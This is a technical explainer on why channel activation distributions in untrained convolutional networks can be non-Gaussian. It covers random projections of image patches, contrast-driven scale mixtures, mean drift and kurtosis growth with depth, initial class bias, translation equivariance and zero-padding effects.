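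The second step lets the earlier layers vary again. With the layer before them held fixed, the $N$ input channels are independent draws from one distribution, so by the law of large numbers their average $K$ converges to a fixed value as $N$ grows. The pre-activation is then Gaussian with a fixed variance. In a narrow network, $K$ varies from one random initialization to the next, so the pre-activation's distribution over networks is somewhat heavy-tailed.

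Novak and colleagues proved that untrained convolutional networks converge to a Gaussian process as all hidden layers grow wider together, with or without pooling, and for any stride and common types of padding. In this limit, the pre-activations at any finite set of images and positions are jointly Gaussian. In the proof, the images are fixed and only the weights are random.

### Why a channel can still have two spikes

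Suppose half the patches in a data set are uniformly dark, with all values 0.1, and half are uniformly bright, with all values 0.9. If a filter's weights add up to $S$, the channel takes only the values $0.1S$ and $0.9S$, so its activation distribution is two equal spikes, with kurtosis 1. This happens in every random network, even though each patch's pre-activation is exactly Gaussian across random draws of the weights.

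Combining channels hides the spikes. Subtracting each channel's mean leaves values of $\pm 0.4S$. Since $S$ is Gaussian over random filters, the combined histogram of a layer with many channels is nearly Gaussian, even though no single channel is.

*Filtered Batch Normalization* assumes that pre-activations in an untrained network with Gaussian weights are Gaussian. This is therefore sound for randomness over weights in a wide network, but it does not carry over to randomness over images, which is what a channel's activation distribution measures.

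### One network, many patches

With its weights fixed, a first-layer channel applies the same weighted sum to every patch. Each patch is a point in $n$-dimensional space, and the channel projects these points onto the direction of its weight vector. Independent Gaussian weights make every direction equally likely, so an untrained channel computes a random projection of the patches.

Diaconis and Freedman (1984), in *Asymptotics of Graphical Projection Pursuit*, studied such projections because statisticians explore high-dimensional data by looking for informative low-dimensional views. They showed that, under suitable conditions, most projections are approximately Gaussian. The conditions concern the lengths of the data vectors and the angles between them. If $x$ and $x'$ are two data points picked independently at random, then as the dimension $n$ grows we need

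$$\frac{\|x\|^2}{n} \to v \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{x \cdot x'}{n} \to 0$$

for a constant $v > 0$. Nearly all points must have almost the same length, and nearly all pairs must be almost perpendicular. For channels, we can subtract the average patch before checking this, because it only shifts the channel's mean.

Dümbgen and Zerial (2011) proved in *On Low-Dimensional Projections of High-Dimensional Distributions* that these conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. Their proof considers two independent data points under the same random projection. A version of this argument for Gaussian weights shows what each condition does.

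Let $H_w(t)$ be the share of patches for which a filter with weights $w$ gives a value of at most $t$. The average of $H_w(t)$ over random filters is the cumulative distribution of a mixture of the Gaussians from the previous derivation, with one Gaussian of variance $s^2\|x\|^2$ for each patch $x$. If all patches have the same norm $\|x\|$, these Gaussians are identical and the average histogram is Gaussian.

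An individual filter can still differ from this average. The variance of $H_w(t)$ over filters is

$$\operatorname{Var}_w H_w(t) = \text{average over pairs } (x,x') \text{ of } \operatorname{Cov}_w\big(\mathbf{1}[w\cdot x \le t],\; \mathbf{1}[w\cdot x' \le t]\big)$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Over random weights, $w\cdot x$ and $w\cdot x'$ are jointly Gaussian with covariance $s^2\, x\cdot x'$. For perpendicular patches this covariance is zero, so the two values are independent and the pair adds nothing to the variance. If nearly all pairs are almost perpendicular, nearly every filter has almost the same histogram as the average.

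In the dark-and-bright data set, the centred patches all have the same length, so the average histogram is Gaussian. But the patches also all lie on one line, so the histograms of individual channels never come to resemble the average.

Independent pixels with mean zero and a fixed, finite variance meet both conditions. The squared length is a sum of $n$ independent terms, so the average of those terms approaches a constant as $n$ grows, and the products in $x\cdot x'$ average to nearly zero. *A concentration theorem for projections* (2012) also credits Diaconis and Freedman with this case, in which the limit is a single Gaussian. *Quantitative asymptotics of graphical projection pursuit* (2008) gives versions of the result for a finite number of points in a fixed dimension, as in an actual network.

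### Are image patches nearly perpendicular?

Neighbouring pixels are strongly dependent. Huang and Mumford (1999), in *Statistics of Natural Images and Models*, measured the logarithm of light intensity in about 4,000 photographs. The standard deviation was 0.79 for single pixels and 0.26 for differences between horizontal neighbours. For two pixels with equal variance $\sigma^2$ and correlation $\rho$, the variance of the difference is $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$, so the correlation here is about 0.95.

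With such strong correlations, the patches vary mainly along one direction, overall brightness. Huang (2000), in the thesis *Statistics of Natural Images and Models*, used the discrete cosine transform to split 8×8 patches into 64 perpendicular patterns. One pattern is the patch's mean brightness, and the others are waves of increasing frequency. The brightness component had a standard deviation of 5.54, and no other component's exceeded 1.07. Brightness accounts for about 81% of the total variance, which is the sum of the squared standard deviations.

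We can turn this into a measure of how far the patches are from perpendicular. If the patterns are uncorrelated and have variances $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$, then

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(x\cdot x')^2\big]}{\big(\mathbb{E}\|x\|^2\big)^2} = \frac{\sum_k \lambda_k^2}{\left(\sum_k \lambda_k\right)^2}$$

This ratio is 1 if all patches lie on one line and $1/n$ if their variance is the same in all $n$ directions. Huang's standard deviations give 0.67, whereas 64 directions of equal variance would give 0.016. Removing each patch's mean brightness lowers the ratio to 0.07, roughly what 14 directions of equal variance would give.

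Ordinary random filters therefore don't meet the condition, because their weights rarely add up to zero. Based on Huang's figures, brightness contributes more than half the variance in about 63% of random 8×8 filters. The channels these filters produce largely reproduce the distribution of local brightness, or its mirror image if the weights add up to a negative number. That distribution had a kurtosis of 4.83 in Huang's data.

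When a filter's weights add up to zero, brightness cancels out and the condition holds much better. Different random filters should then have similarly shaped histograms. Huang found that they do, but the shape was not Gaussian.

| Filter applied to photographs | Kurtosis | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Single pixel | 4.56 | Huang and Mumford |
| Difference between horizontal neighbours | 17.43 | Huang and Mumford |
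| Mean of an 8×8 patch | 4.83 | Huang |
| Ten random 8×8 filters, uniform weights shifted to sum to zero | 7.0 to 8.5 | Huang |
| Ten random 8×8 filters, half the weights +1 and half −1 | 5.9 to 6.6 | Huang |

The difference between neighbours is the edge filter from the first section. Huang and Mumford warn against taking its kurtosis too literally, because a few outliers affect it strongly. The random filters are more relevant here because nobody designed or trained them, and all 20 had a kurtosis well above 3.

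### Do image patches have equal lengths?

After we remove a patch's mean brightness, its length measures contrast. A patch of clear sky has almost none, while a patch of foliage or a building's edge has a lot. The equal-length condition therefore fails in photographs, which makes the tails heavy.

In *Nonlinear Extraction of Independent Components of Natural Images Using Radial Gaussianization*, Lyu and Simoncelli (2009) provide a way to separate the effect of contrast from that of correlation. They took square blocks of pixels from ten photographs, removed the local mean, and transformed the blocks so that their components were uncorrelated and had equal variance. They then projected the blocks onto many random directions and measured the kurtosis of each projection.

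They compared the results with two artificial data sets. In one, they kept the lengths of the transformed blocks but randomised their directions. In the other, they kept the distribution of each component but drew the components independently, which removed the tendency of a block's components to be large or small together.

With independent components, the kurtosis approached 3 as the blocks grew from 3×3 to 15×15, as the central limit theorem predicts. The kurtosis of the real blocks stayed substantially higher at every size, and its average was close to that of the data with randomised directions. Varying lengths are therefore enough to reproduce most of the heavy tail, without any particular edges or textures. Kurtosis varied somewhat more between directions in the real blocks than in the randomised data, so the real blocks' directions are not completely random.

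### Varying contrast gives a Gaussian scale mixture

Dümbgen and Zerial also cover data whose lengths differ. If pairs are still nearly perpendicular and $\|x\|^2/n$ has a limiting distribution $R$ instead of a single limiting value, most projections approach

$$Q = \int \mathcal{N}(0, v)\, R(dv)$$

This is a Gaussian scale mixture. We can sample from it by drawing a variance $V$ from $R$ and then a Gaussian value with that variance. In a channel, the contrast of a randomly chosen patch sets the variance, and the angle between the patch and the filter supplies the Gaussian part.

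Since a Gaussian with variance $V$ has a fourth moment of $3V^2$, the mixture has kurtosis

$$\kappa = \frac{3\,\mathbb{E}[V^2]}{(\mathbb{E}[V])^2} = 3\left(1 + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(V)}{(\mathbb{E}[V])^2}\right)$$

The kurtosis is 3 if $V$ is constant and higher otherwise. Varying contrast can therefore only add to the kurtosis.

For example, suppose nine tenths of all patches have low contrast and give a variance of 1, while the remaining tenth have three times the contrast and give a variance of 9. Then

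$$\mathbb{E}[V] = 0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 9 = 1.8, \qquad \mathbb{E}[V^2] = 0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 81 = 9$$

$$\kappa = \frac{3 \times 9}{1.8^2} = \frac{27}{3.24} \approx 8.3$$

The kurtosis is almost three times that of a Gaussian, even though the weights are random and untrained. The overall standard deviation is $\sqrt{1.8} \approx 1.34$, and about 1.8% of values lie more than three standard deviations from zero, compared with 0.27% for a Gaussian. Almost all of these values come from the high-contrast patches.

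Batch normalisation divides all of a channel's values by the same number, so it doesn't remove this tail. Dividing each value by its own local scale can remove the tail. Wainwright and Simoncelli (1999), in *Scale Mixtures of Gaussians and the Statistics of Natural Images*, found that Gaussian scale mixtures accurately describe the responses of wavelets (small wave-shaped filters) to photographs. They estimated each response's hidden scale from the image, and dividing by it made the responses approximately Gaussian.

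Sparse inputs can have the same effect as varying contrast. In an example from Dümbgen and Zerial, each of the $n$ inputs is independently either $\sqrt{n}$ or 0, and on average $\lambda$ of them are non-zero, however large $n$ is. The squared length divided by $n$ is the number of non-zero inputs, whose distribution approaches a Poisson distribution with mean $\lambda$. The formula gives a kurtosis of $3(1 + 1/\lambda)$, or 6 if one input is active on average. The inputs are independent, but the projection doesn't approach a single Gaussian because each sum has only a few non-zero terms.

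### What to expect from a re-initialised control

These results give several predictions for the first layer of an untrained network with Gaussian weights and zero biases.

If we feed one image to many networks and record the value at one position in each, the values should be exactly Gaussian, with variance $s^2\|x\|^2$. This is a useful test of the code that draws the weights, but not a baseline for the activation distribution of a trained channel.

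If we feed a single network noise with independent pixels, each channel should be close to Gaussian over images. The kurtosis is exactly 3 for Gaussian noise and averages about 2.88 for uniform noise when each channel has 27 inputs.

With photographs, we should expect kurtosis above 3 in many untrained channels. We can calculate one baseline without building a network. If we subtract each channel's mean and combine a large number of random channels, the kurtosis approaches

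$$\frac{3\,\mathbb{E}\|x-\bar{x}\|^4}{\left(\mathbb{E}\|x-\bar{x}\|^2\right)^2}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average patch. This number depends only on the images and their preprocessing. Individual channels can lie well away from it when brightness dominates, as the two spikes showed, so the control still has to measure them one by one.

Following Wainwright and Simoncelli's normalisation, we can also take filters whose weights add up to zero and divide each pre-activation by the contrast of its patch, leaving out patches with no contrast. We then measure the kurtosis again in both the trained and the untrained network. If the untrained channels lose their heavy tails and the trained ones keep them, varying contrast cannot account for the heavy tails in the trained network. A filter that responds strongly to one pattern and weakly to others of equal contrast would keep its heavy tails after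 this division.

The theorem doesn't determine whether channels in deeper layers look Gaussian. Filters there receive ReLU outputs, which are never negative, so the patches share a large positive component that only shifts each channel's mean. The shape of the distribution depends on how the remaining variation spreads over directions and how much its length differs from patch to patch, and both can change with every layer.

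## When do untrained channels stop looking Gaussian?

In a wide untrained network, the values that one fixed image produces across random draws of the weights are close to Gaussian at every depth. When an untrained network has finite width and many layers, as networks in use do, each channel's values drift away from zero relative to their spread, and the tails over random draws grow heavier from layer to layer. A histogram of a single channel shows the drift but may not show the heavier tails.

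### Variance over images and variance over networks

He initialisation keeps the variance of the pre-activations the same in every layer, but that variance combines both kinds of randomness. Luther and Seung (2019), in *Sample Variance Decay in Randomly Initialized ReLU Networks*, split it into two terms:

$$\sigma^2 = v^2 + m^2$$

Here $v^2$ is a unit's variance over images within one network, averaged over networks, and $m^2$ is the square of its mean over images, also averaged over networks. Suppose a unit gives 4 and 6 on two images in one network, and −6 and −4 in another. The total variance is 26, of which 25 comes from the difference between the two networks' means and 1 from the variation between images. Using $\sigma$ as the width of either network's histogram would overestimate that width about fivefold.

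To follow the split through the layers, we can pass two unrelated images through the same network. Let $c$ be the average product of a unit's two values, divided by $\sigma^2$. Because the images are independent draws, the average product equals $m^2$, so $c = m^2/\sigma^2$ and the images' share of the variance is $1-c$. In an infinitely wide ReLU network with He initialisation, the value of $c$ in one layer determines its value in the next:

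$$c' = \frac{\sqrt{1-c^2} + c\,(\pi - \arccos c)}{\pi}$$

If the inputs have independent components with mean zero, two unrelated inputs start at $c=0$, and their first-layer pre-activations are independent Gaussians. After ReLU, a standard Gaussian has mean $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$ and mean square $1/2$, so the first step raises $c$ to $\frac{1}{2\pi} \big/ \frac{1}{2} = 1/\pi$, or about 0.318. This happens because ReLU gives every unit a positive mean, which the two inputs share even when they are unrelated. The random weights of the next layer then turn these shared positive means into a different mean for each unit.

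| ReLUs passed | $c$ | Images' share of variance | Units with over 90% of values on one side of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.318 | 0.682 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.494 | 0.506 | 19% |
| 3 | 0.605 | 0.395 | 30% |
| 5 | 0.736 | 0.264 | 44% |
| 10 | 0.872 | 0.128 | 62% |
| 50 | 0.988 | 0.012 | 89% |

The last column also requires the shape of each unit's distribution over inputs. *Initial Guessing Bias* (Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi, 2023) gives this shape for wide fully connected networks with Gaussian inputs. With the weights fixed, each output unit has a Gaussian distribution over the inputs, and each unit's mean is itself drawn from a Gaussian.

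The images' share shrinks slowly because the slope of the map approaches 1 as $c$ approaches 1. By the tenth ReLU, though, most units are almost always on or almost always off. The expected fraction of zeros is still one half, but few individual units are zero about half the time.

The calculation assumes centred, independent inputs. Photographs fed in with pixel values between 0 and 1 share a large positive component, so $c$ starts well above zero. If $c$ starts near 0.49, for example, the first layer has roughly the split that centred noise reaches after two ReLUs.

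Width matters too. Luther and Seung simulated 50-layer networks with 30 to 3,000 units per layer. The ratio of mean to spread grew more slowly in the narrower networks, and the infinite-width prediction was an upper limit.

They then measured two untrained convolutional networks, with 30 random initialisations of each. In ALL-CNN-C, which has nine convolutional layers, the ratio rose in every layer on CIFAR-10 and ended above the prediction for a wide fully connected network. They attribute the excess to global pooling, the final step, which averages each channel over all positions and so removes variation within an image but keeps the mean. They ran U-Net, a network for outlining objects in images, on microscope pictures of neurons. Its ratio rose faster than predicted up to about layer 12, probably because of max pooling, and then fell. They attribute the fall mainly to skip connections,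 which carry the outputs of early layers directly to late ones.

Training quickly changed the ratio of each channel's mean to its spread. Luther and Seung also started both networks with biases that cancelled each channel's mean, and compared them with uncorrected versions. After a few thousand training steps, the corrected and uncorrected versions had similar ratios in every layer, so in these two networks the trained ratio depends little on the drift at initialisation.

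### Batch normalisation stops the drift

Batch normalisation sets $m^2$ to zero, so the images again account for all the variance and every layer starts from the top row of the table. One ReLU and one layer of random weights then lower the images' share to 0.682. This multiplies the standard deviation by $\sqrt{0.682} \approx 0.826$, and the next normalisation undoes it by multiplying by 1.21.

Luther and Seung tested that factor indirectly. If each normalisation magnifies the signal by a factor of 1.21, it should also magnify the gradients that flow back through it, changing the logarithm of the squared gradient by 0.383 per layer. In simulated networks with 50 layers of 3,000 units, the logarithm changed by 0.381 per layer.

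In a re-initialised control without recalibrated normalisation layers, the drift returns in full.

### Untrained networks that favour one class

The outputs of a classifier are pre-activations as well, so their means also drift apart. A network can then assign most images to one class before it has learned anything, which Francazi and colleagues call initial guessing bias. They measure it by the ratio

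$$\gamma = \frac{\text{variance of the outputs' means over networks}}{\text{variance of an output over images}} = \frac{m^2}{v^2} = \frac{c}{1-c}$$

A two-class network chooses the class with the larger output, so its choice depends on the sign of the difference between the two outputs. Taking this difference doubles both variances and leaves their ratio the same. The last column of the table therefore also gives the share of untrained two-class networks that put over 90% of inputs in one class. This share is 6% with one hidden layer, 30% with three and 62% with ten. At $\gamma = 1$ every split between the classes is equally likely, and networks with two hidden layers come very close to this, with $\gamma \approx 0.98$.

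For networks with one hidden layer, Francazi and colleagues proved that the bias appears exactly when the hidden units have a non-zero mean over the inputs after activation and pooling. With centred inputs, tanh keeps this mean at zero but ReLU does not. Adding layers can amplify an existing bias but cannot create one.

Max pooling can raise $c$ faster than ReLU alone. If a layer takes the largest of four independent ReLU outputs, the result is nearly always positive and varies less relative to its mean, so one layer raises $c$ from 0 to about 0.71, compared with 0.32 without pooling. That gives $\gamma \approx 2.4$, and about 41% of networks would put over 90% of inputs in one class. In a convolutional network, the pooled values come from neighbouring positions and are correlated, so each pooling layer should have a smaller effect.

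The theory covers fully connected networks, but the bias also occurs in convolutional ones. Francazi and colleagues ran the cat and dog images of CIFAR-10 through untrained networks with two convolutional layers, each followed by pooling. Networks with tanh and average pooling most often classified half of the images as dogs, while those with ReLU and max pooling most often classified all or none of them as dogs. The average across all initialisations is still one half, because the bias is equally likely to be towards either class.

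Whether normalisation removes this bias depends on where it is placed. Francazi, Lucchi and colleagues (2025), in *Where You Place the Norm Matters*, compared normalisation before and after ReLU in fully connected networks, on random inputs and on CIFAR-10. Placing it after ReLU kept the split near one half. Placing it before, as most convolutional networks do, left a bias or amplified it, depending on the network's depth and the type of normalisation. Centring the pre-activations makes each channel positive about half the time, but ReLU then gives the values a positive mean, and they reach the output layer uncentred.

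When a task has equal numbers of cats and dogs, a network that always answers "dog" is right only half the time, so training has to remove that bias. Balanced predictions in a trained network can therefore be learned, even though people wouldn't usually think of them as a feature.

### Tails over random weights

Other studies fix one input, redraw the weights many times, and examine how heavy the tails of a unit's values are. Much of this work comes from research on Bayesian neural networks, where the distribution of the initial weights serves as the prior, or belief before seeing data.

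Vladimirova, Verbeek and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Priors in Bayesian Neural Networks at the Unit Level*, proved that a unit in layer $\ell$ satisfies

$$P(|z| \ge x) \le a \exp\left(-b\,x^{1/\theta}\right), \qquad \theta = \frac{\ell}{2}$$

for positive constants $a$ and $b$. A distribution with such a bound is sub-Weibull with tail parameter $\theta$. The tail can fall like $e^{-bx^2}$ in the first layer, as for a Gaussian, but like $e^{-bx}$ in the second and $e^{-bx^{2/3}}$ in the third.

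A chain with one unit per layer shows where the exponent comes from. After two layers, its value is the input times two Gaussian weights. The most likely way for their product to exceed a large $x$ is for both to be about $\sqrt{x}$. Each weight is that large with probability roughly $e^{-x/2}$, so both are with probability roughly $e^{-x}$. With $\ell$ weights, each only has to reach $x^{1/\ell}$, so the exponent is proportional to $x^{2/\ell}$.

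The theorem requires Gaussian weights and an activation function that, like ReLU, keeps growing in at least one direction. Tanh bounds the units' outputs, so the tails stay sub-Gaussian. The theorem extends to convolutional networks, where $\ell$ counts convolutional and fully connected layers. Pooling layers don't change the tail parameter.

An upper bound alone doesn't prove that a tail is heavy. In *Bayesian neural network unit priors and generalized Weibull-tail property*, Vladimirova, Arbel and Girard (2021) proved the matching lower bound that was missing for fully connected ReLU networks with any finite number of units per layer.

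Batch normalisation prevents the tail parameter from growing indefinitely with depth. It computes its shift and scale from the same random network, and in a batch of $n$ values none can lie more than $\sqrt{n-1}$ standard deviations from the mean. The normalised values are therefore bounded over random weights, which makes the next layer's weighted sum of them sub-Gaussian. Vladimirova and colleagues state that normalisation has no influence on the tails, since shifting and scaling leave the tail parameter unchanged, but that argument works if the shift and scale are constants, which they aren't in batch normalisation.

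### How width and depth set the kurtosis

Wide networks approach a Gaussian even though the tail parameter doesn't depend on width. This is possible because the parameter describes only the far end of the tail, and in a wide network the heavy part starts at values that almost never occur. Kurtosis better indicates the practical size of the effect.

Grzejdziak-Zdziarski, Tax and Loog (2026), in *The Vanishing Empirical Variance in Randomly Initialized Deep ReLU Networks*, derived how the kurtosis over random weights and random inputs together changes from layer to layer in fully connected networks. For plain ReLU, Gaussian weights and a constant width $w$, their equations reduce to a single factor once the first random layer has acted:

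$$\kappa_{\ell+1} = \kappa_\ell\left(1 + \frac{5}{w}\right)$$

The 5 comes from ReLU. When the pre-activation is a standard Gaussian, the square of the post-activation has a variance of 5 times the square of its mean. Averaging over $w$ units divides this ratio by $w$, leaving some random variation in the overall size of the layer's activations. That size multiplies every pre-activation in the next layer, so the variations compound.

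Starting from a Gaussian layer with kurtosis 3, we get:

| Width | After 10 more layers | After 50 more layers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 173 | about 1.9 billion |
| 100 | 4.9 | 34 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 3.9 |

Grzejdziak-Zdziarski and colleagues proved that the kurtosis grows without limit in any such network whose width stays bounded. The total variance stays constant, so a few networks must have enormous outputs while the large majority have tiny ones. The researchers ran the CIFAR-10 training images through 10,000 random networks of width 10. After 80 layers, 90% of the networks had an output variance below 0.001 over the images. They hypothesize that convolutional networks behave similarly, perhaps with faster kurtosis growth because positions share weights.

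Wolinski and Arbel (2022) tested the Gaussian assumption in *Gaussian Pre-Activations in Neural Networks*. They passed one CIFAR-10 image through 100-layer fully connected networks, using 10,000 draws of the weights, then applied a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to the standardised values. The test rejected a Gaussian distribution at widths 10, 100 and 1,000 with ReLU, but only at width 10 with tanh.

The rejection at width 1,000 is consistent with the formula, which gives a kurtosis of about 4.9 in the hundredth layer. But with 10,000 samples, the test rejects at a distance of about 0.014 from a Gaussian, so the departure may be small. The experiments with LeNet, a small convolutional network, concerned training and did not test whether its pre-activations were Gaussian.

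### Residual networks

Residual networks add each layer's input to its output through a skip connection, which makes very deep networks easier to train. Li, Nica and Roy (2021), in *The Future is Log-Gaussian*, studied fully connected ones in which depth $d$ and width $n$ grow together. For a fixed input, the outputs at initialisation have the form

$$z_{\text{out}} = s\, e^{G/2} Z$$

where $s$ is a constant set by the input's length and the architecture, $Z$ is a vector of independent standard Gaussians, and $G$ is one random number that all outputs share. In the limit $G$ is Gaussian, so the factor $e^{G/2}$ is log-Gaussian (its logarithm is Gaussian).

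This distribution is a Gaussian scale mixture over networks, with kurtosis $3e^{\operatorname{Var}(G)}$. Without skip connections, $\operatorname{Var}(G)$ is about $5d/n$, which agrees with the kurtosis growing by a factor of $1+5/n$ in each of $d$ layers. If the skip connection and the new layer each have a weight of $1/\sqrt{2}$, the coefficient 5 drops to 2.25, but correlations between layers add to the variance. In simulations with 100 units per layer, activations already differed clearly from the infinite-width prediction at ten layers.

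The theorem for ordinary residual networks relies on a conjecture, supported by simulations, about how close each layer's direction is to uniformly random. Li, Nica and Roy do not need the conjecture for a modified design that randomly flips the sign of each unit's input to ReLU.

They also found that slightly fewer than half of the ReLUs in an ordinary residual network are active at initialisation. Flipping a filter's sign no longer exchanges zeros and positive values exactly, because the skip connection adds a term that the filter doesn't control. Each layer's deviation from one half is of order $1/n$, so one half is still a good baseline for the share of zeros in wide residual networks.

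### What carries over to one channel's histogram

A channel's output can have a heavy tail over random weights and any histogram over images. In a chain of three units without ReLU, the output is $w_3 w_2 w_1 x$. For a fixed input $x$, the output's kurtosis over Gaussian weights is $3^3 = 27$. In any one network the weights are constants, so the output's histogram over inputs has the same kurtosis as $x$.

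Like varying contrast, the shared factor $e^{G/2}$ makes the channel's tail heavier if it varies from image to image. If it is nearly the same for all images in a network, it only rescales the channel and leaves the kurtosis unchanged. Results for a single fixed input don't show how much the factor varies across images.

| Result | What is random | Convolutions | One channel's histogram |
|---|---|---|---|
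| Falling share of variance from images (Luther and Seung) | Weights and images, separately | Measured in two networks | Applies to mean relative to spread |
| Gaussian around a random centre (Francazi and colleagues) | Images, in one network | Only the class bias, by experiment | Applies, for wide networks and Gaussian inputs |
| Sub-Weibull tails (Vladimirova and colleagues) | Weights | Proved | Does not transfer |
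| Growing kurtosis (Grzejdziak-Zdziarski and colleagues) | Weights and inputs together | Hypothesis | Does not transfer |
| Test of Gaussian pre-activations (Wolinski and Arbel) | Weights | Not tested | Does not transfer |
| Log-Gaussian factor (Li, Nica and Roy) | Weights | Not covered | Does not transfer |

Depth can still produce heavy tails over images in a single untrained network, because the means drift. A Gaussian pre-activation with mean zero has a kurtosis of about 5.4 after ReLU. If the mean is so low that only 10% of the values are positive, the kurtosis after ReLU is about 39, because ReLU sets the other 90% to zero. In the wide network of the first table, 3% of units are positive on fewer than 10% of inputs after one ReLU, and 31% are after ten. The share of units with very heavy-tailed post-activations therefore grows about tenfold, even though the network is untrained and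 none of its pre-activations are heavy-tailed.

Post-activation tails that grow heavier with depth don't necessarily come from learning, because uncentred channels can produce them in untrained networks, particularly those without normalisation. Working batch normalisation before each ReLU removes this cause by centring every channel. Pre-activation tails that grow heavier with depth would be stronger evidence of learning, since the theory for wide networks with Gaussian inputs predicts no such growth. Networks with a few hundred channels per layer and photographs as inputs meet neither condition, so the size of the untrained effect has to be measured layer by layer in a re-initialised control.

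## What does translation equivariance force on the statistics?

A convolutional layer applies the same filter at every position, so shifting an image shifts each channel by the same amount. This property, translation equivariance, holds for any weights, trained or untrained. If the images are also statistically alike at every position, each channel must have the same distribution at every position. Equivariance doesn't constrain the shape of that distribution, and padding, ordinary photographs and some normalisation layers can make it differ between positions.

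### The proof

Take a signal of $N$ values arranged in a circle, so that position $N$ is position 0 again. A filter with weights $w_d$ and bias $b$ computes

$$z(p) = b + \sum_d w_d\, x(p+d)$$

with all positions counted modulo $N$. Now shift the signal by $s$ places, so that $x'(p) = x(p-s)$. The new output is

$$z'(p) = b + \sum_d w_d\, x'(p+d) = b + \sum_d w_d\, x(p-s+d) = z(p-s)$$

which is the old output shifted by $s$ places. The argument never uses the values of the weights. Extra input channels only add a second sum. ReLU treats every value separately, and batch normalisation with stored averages applies the same scale and shift everywhere, so both preserve the property. A stack of such layers preserves it too, because each layer passes the shift on to the next.

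For example, the edge filter with weights −1 and +1 turns the circular signal (0, 0, 4, 1) into (0, 4, −3, −1). Shifting the signal one place to the right gives (1, 0, 0, 4), which the filter turns into (−1, 0, 4, −3). These are the same four values shifted one place to the right, so the channel's histogram is the same for both signals.

### From equivariance to stationarity

Let $X$ be a randomly chosen image, $T_s$ a shift by $s$ places, and $f$ the part of the network that computes one channel. Images are stationary if $T_sX$ has the same distribution as $X$ for every $s$. Then

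$$T_s f(X) = f(T_s X) \overset{d}{=} f(X)$$

where the first step is equivariance and $\overset{d}{=}$ means "has the same distribution as". The channel is therefore stationary as well. Its mean, variance, share of zeros and kurtosis are the same at every position, and the correlation between two positions depends only on the displacement between them.

Under these conditions, a trained channel has the same activation statistics at every position because of the architecture, and a channel with random weights would too. Researchers can impose the conditions by giving every image a random circular shift and using circular padding, which fills the border with values from the opposite side. If the statistics of an unstrided network then differ between positions by more than sampling noise, the code has a bug.

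Stationarity doesn't determine the shape of the distribution. On photographs, a channel that copies single pixels has a much lower kurtosis than the edge filter, but both would be stationary on stationary images. Training could raise a channel's kurtosis from 5 to 50 at every position without violating equivariance.

Equivariance also differs from invariance, where a shift leaves the output unchanged. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, point out that summing an equivariant channel over all positions gives an invariant number, because a shift only reorders the terms. Many classifiers lack this invariance before training. Biscione and Bowers (2021), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation*, taught networks to recognise objects at one location and tested them across the whole canvas.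 Networks pretrained on ImageNet did better at new locations than networks that started from random weights. Among those that started from random weights, only DenseNet-121 was consistently accurate at new locations.

### What to expect when the conditions fail

| Departure | Untrained network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Zero padding | On average, weaker responses at edges and weakest at corners | Larger differences relative to the channel's spread, and channels that respond to particular borders |
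| Stride and pooling | A one-pixel shift changes the values, but positions still share one distribution | The same, with larger changes where channels respond to narrowly localised patterns |
| Centred subjects | Channels follow the usual layout of brightness and contrast | Channels for particular objects respond most where those objects usually appear |
| Normalisation over positions | Probably at most a faint border effect in the interior | Interior positions can differ strongly if the task rewards it |

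### Zero padding

Zero padding removes part of the input at the border. A 3×3 filter centred on an edge position covers six real cells instead of nine, and at a corner only four. If the input has the same mean square everywhere, the mean square of an untrained pre-activation, averaged over random filters, is therefore 6/9 of its interior value at an edge and 4/9 at a corner. Under He initialisation without normalisation, the loss compounds:

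| Convolutional layers | Edge, relative to interior | Corner, relative to interior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

A channel whose filter weights sum to zero outputs zero inside a uniformly bright area but can respond strongly where that area meets the image border, because the padding there acts like a dark frame.

The zone affected by padding grows by one position per layer, and each position covers more input pixels after each stride. In VGG-16, a standard plain network, the last convolutional layer has 14×14 positions for a 224×224 image, and only the central four of these 196 receive no input from padding. The equivariance proof therefore guarantees very little about the deep layers of such a network.

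Lin, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Unveiling The Mask of Position-Information Pattern Through the Mist of Image Features*, measured how much padding affects activations. They cropped large satellite images and ran each crop twice, once with artificial padding and once with the real surroundings. They reported the average absolute difference in a late layer, both as it was and relative to the spread of the activations. With zero padding and five networks per setting, they found:

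| Network | Relative, untrained | Relative, trained | Absolute, untrained | Absolute, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 0.07 | 1.23 | 0.013 | 0.018 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.09 | 0.82 | 0.005 | 0.016 |
| EfficientNet | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.040 | 0.047 |

Lin and colleagues conclude that the position signal comes mainly from training, and most of it appeared within the first ten passes through the training data. The relative differences support this for VGG-19 and ResNet-50, but in EfficientNet two thirds of the signal was present before training. In VGG-19 the absolute difference rose by only a third while the relative difference rose 18-fold, which suggests that most of the relative increase came from a smaller spread in the trained activations.

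The untrained VGG-19 also scored 0.0000 with every padding method except zero padding. That is odd, because random filters should respond to changed surroundings too. Perhaps almost no image signal reached this layer. If so, an untrained control with better-scaled weights could score higher.

An earlier method of measuring position information gave the opposite ranking of trained and untrained networks. *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?* (2020) trained a small network to read positions from the activations, and traced the position information to zero padding. When Lin and colleagues repeated this on VGG-19, the small network scored 0.52 (standard deviation 0.12) on untrained networks and 0.14 (standard deviation 0.14) on trained ones.

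Some trained channels specialise in borders. *Padding Aware Neurons* (Garcia-Gasulla, Gimenez-Abalos and Martin-Torres, 2023) compared each channel's distribution along each border with its distribution in the centre. The average Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance within a layer was between 0.1 and 0.3. An ordinary edge detector can also score highly, since padding looks like an edge, so the paper also compared the border values with only the most extreme central values. About 2% of filters in three trained networks passed both tests. For two examples, replacing the zero padding with mirrored pixels made the border distributions similar to the central one. The study included no untrained networks, and some random filters might also pass, because a random filter can have unusually large weights in the cells that fall on the padding.

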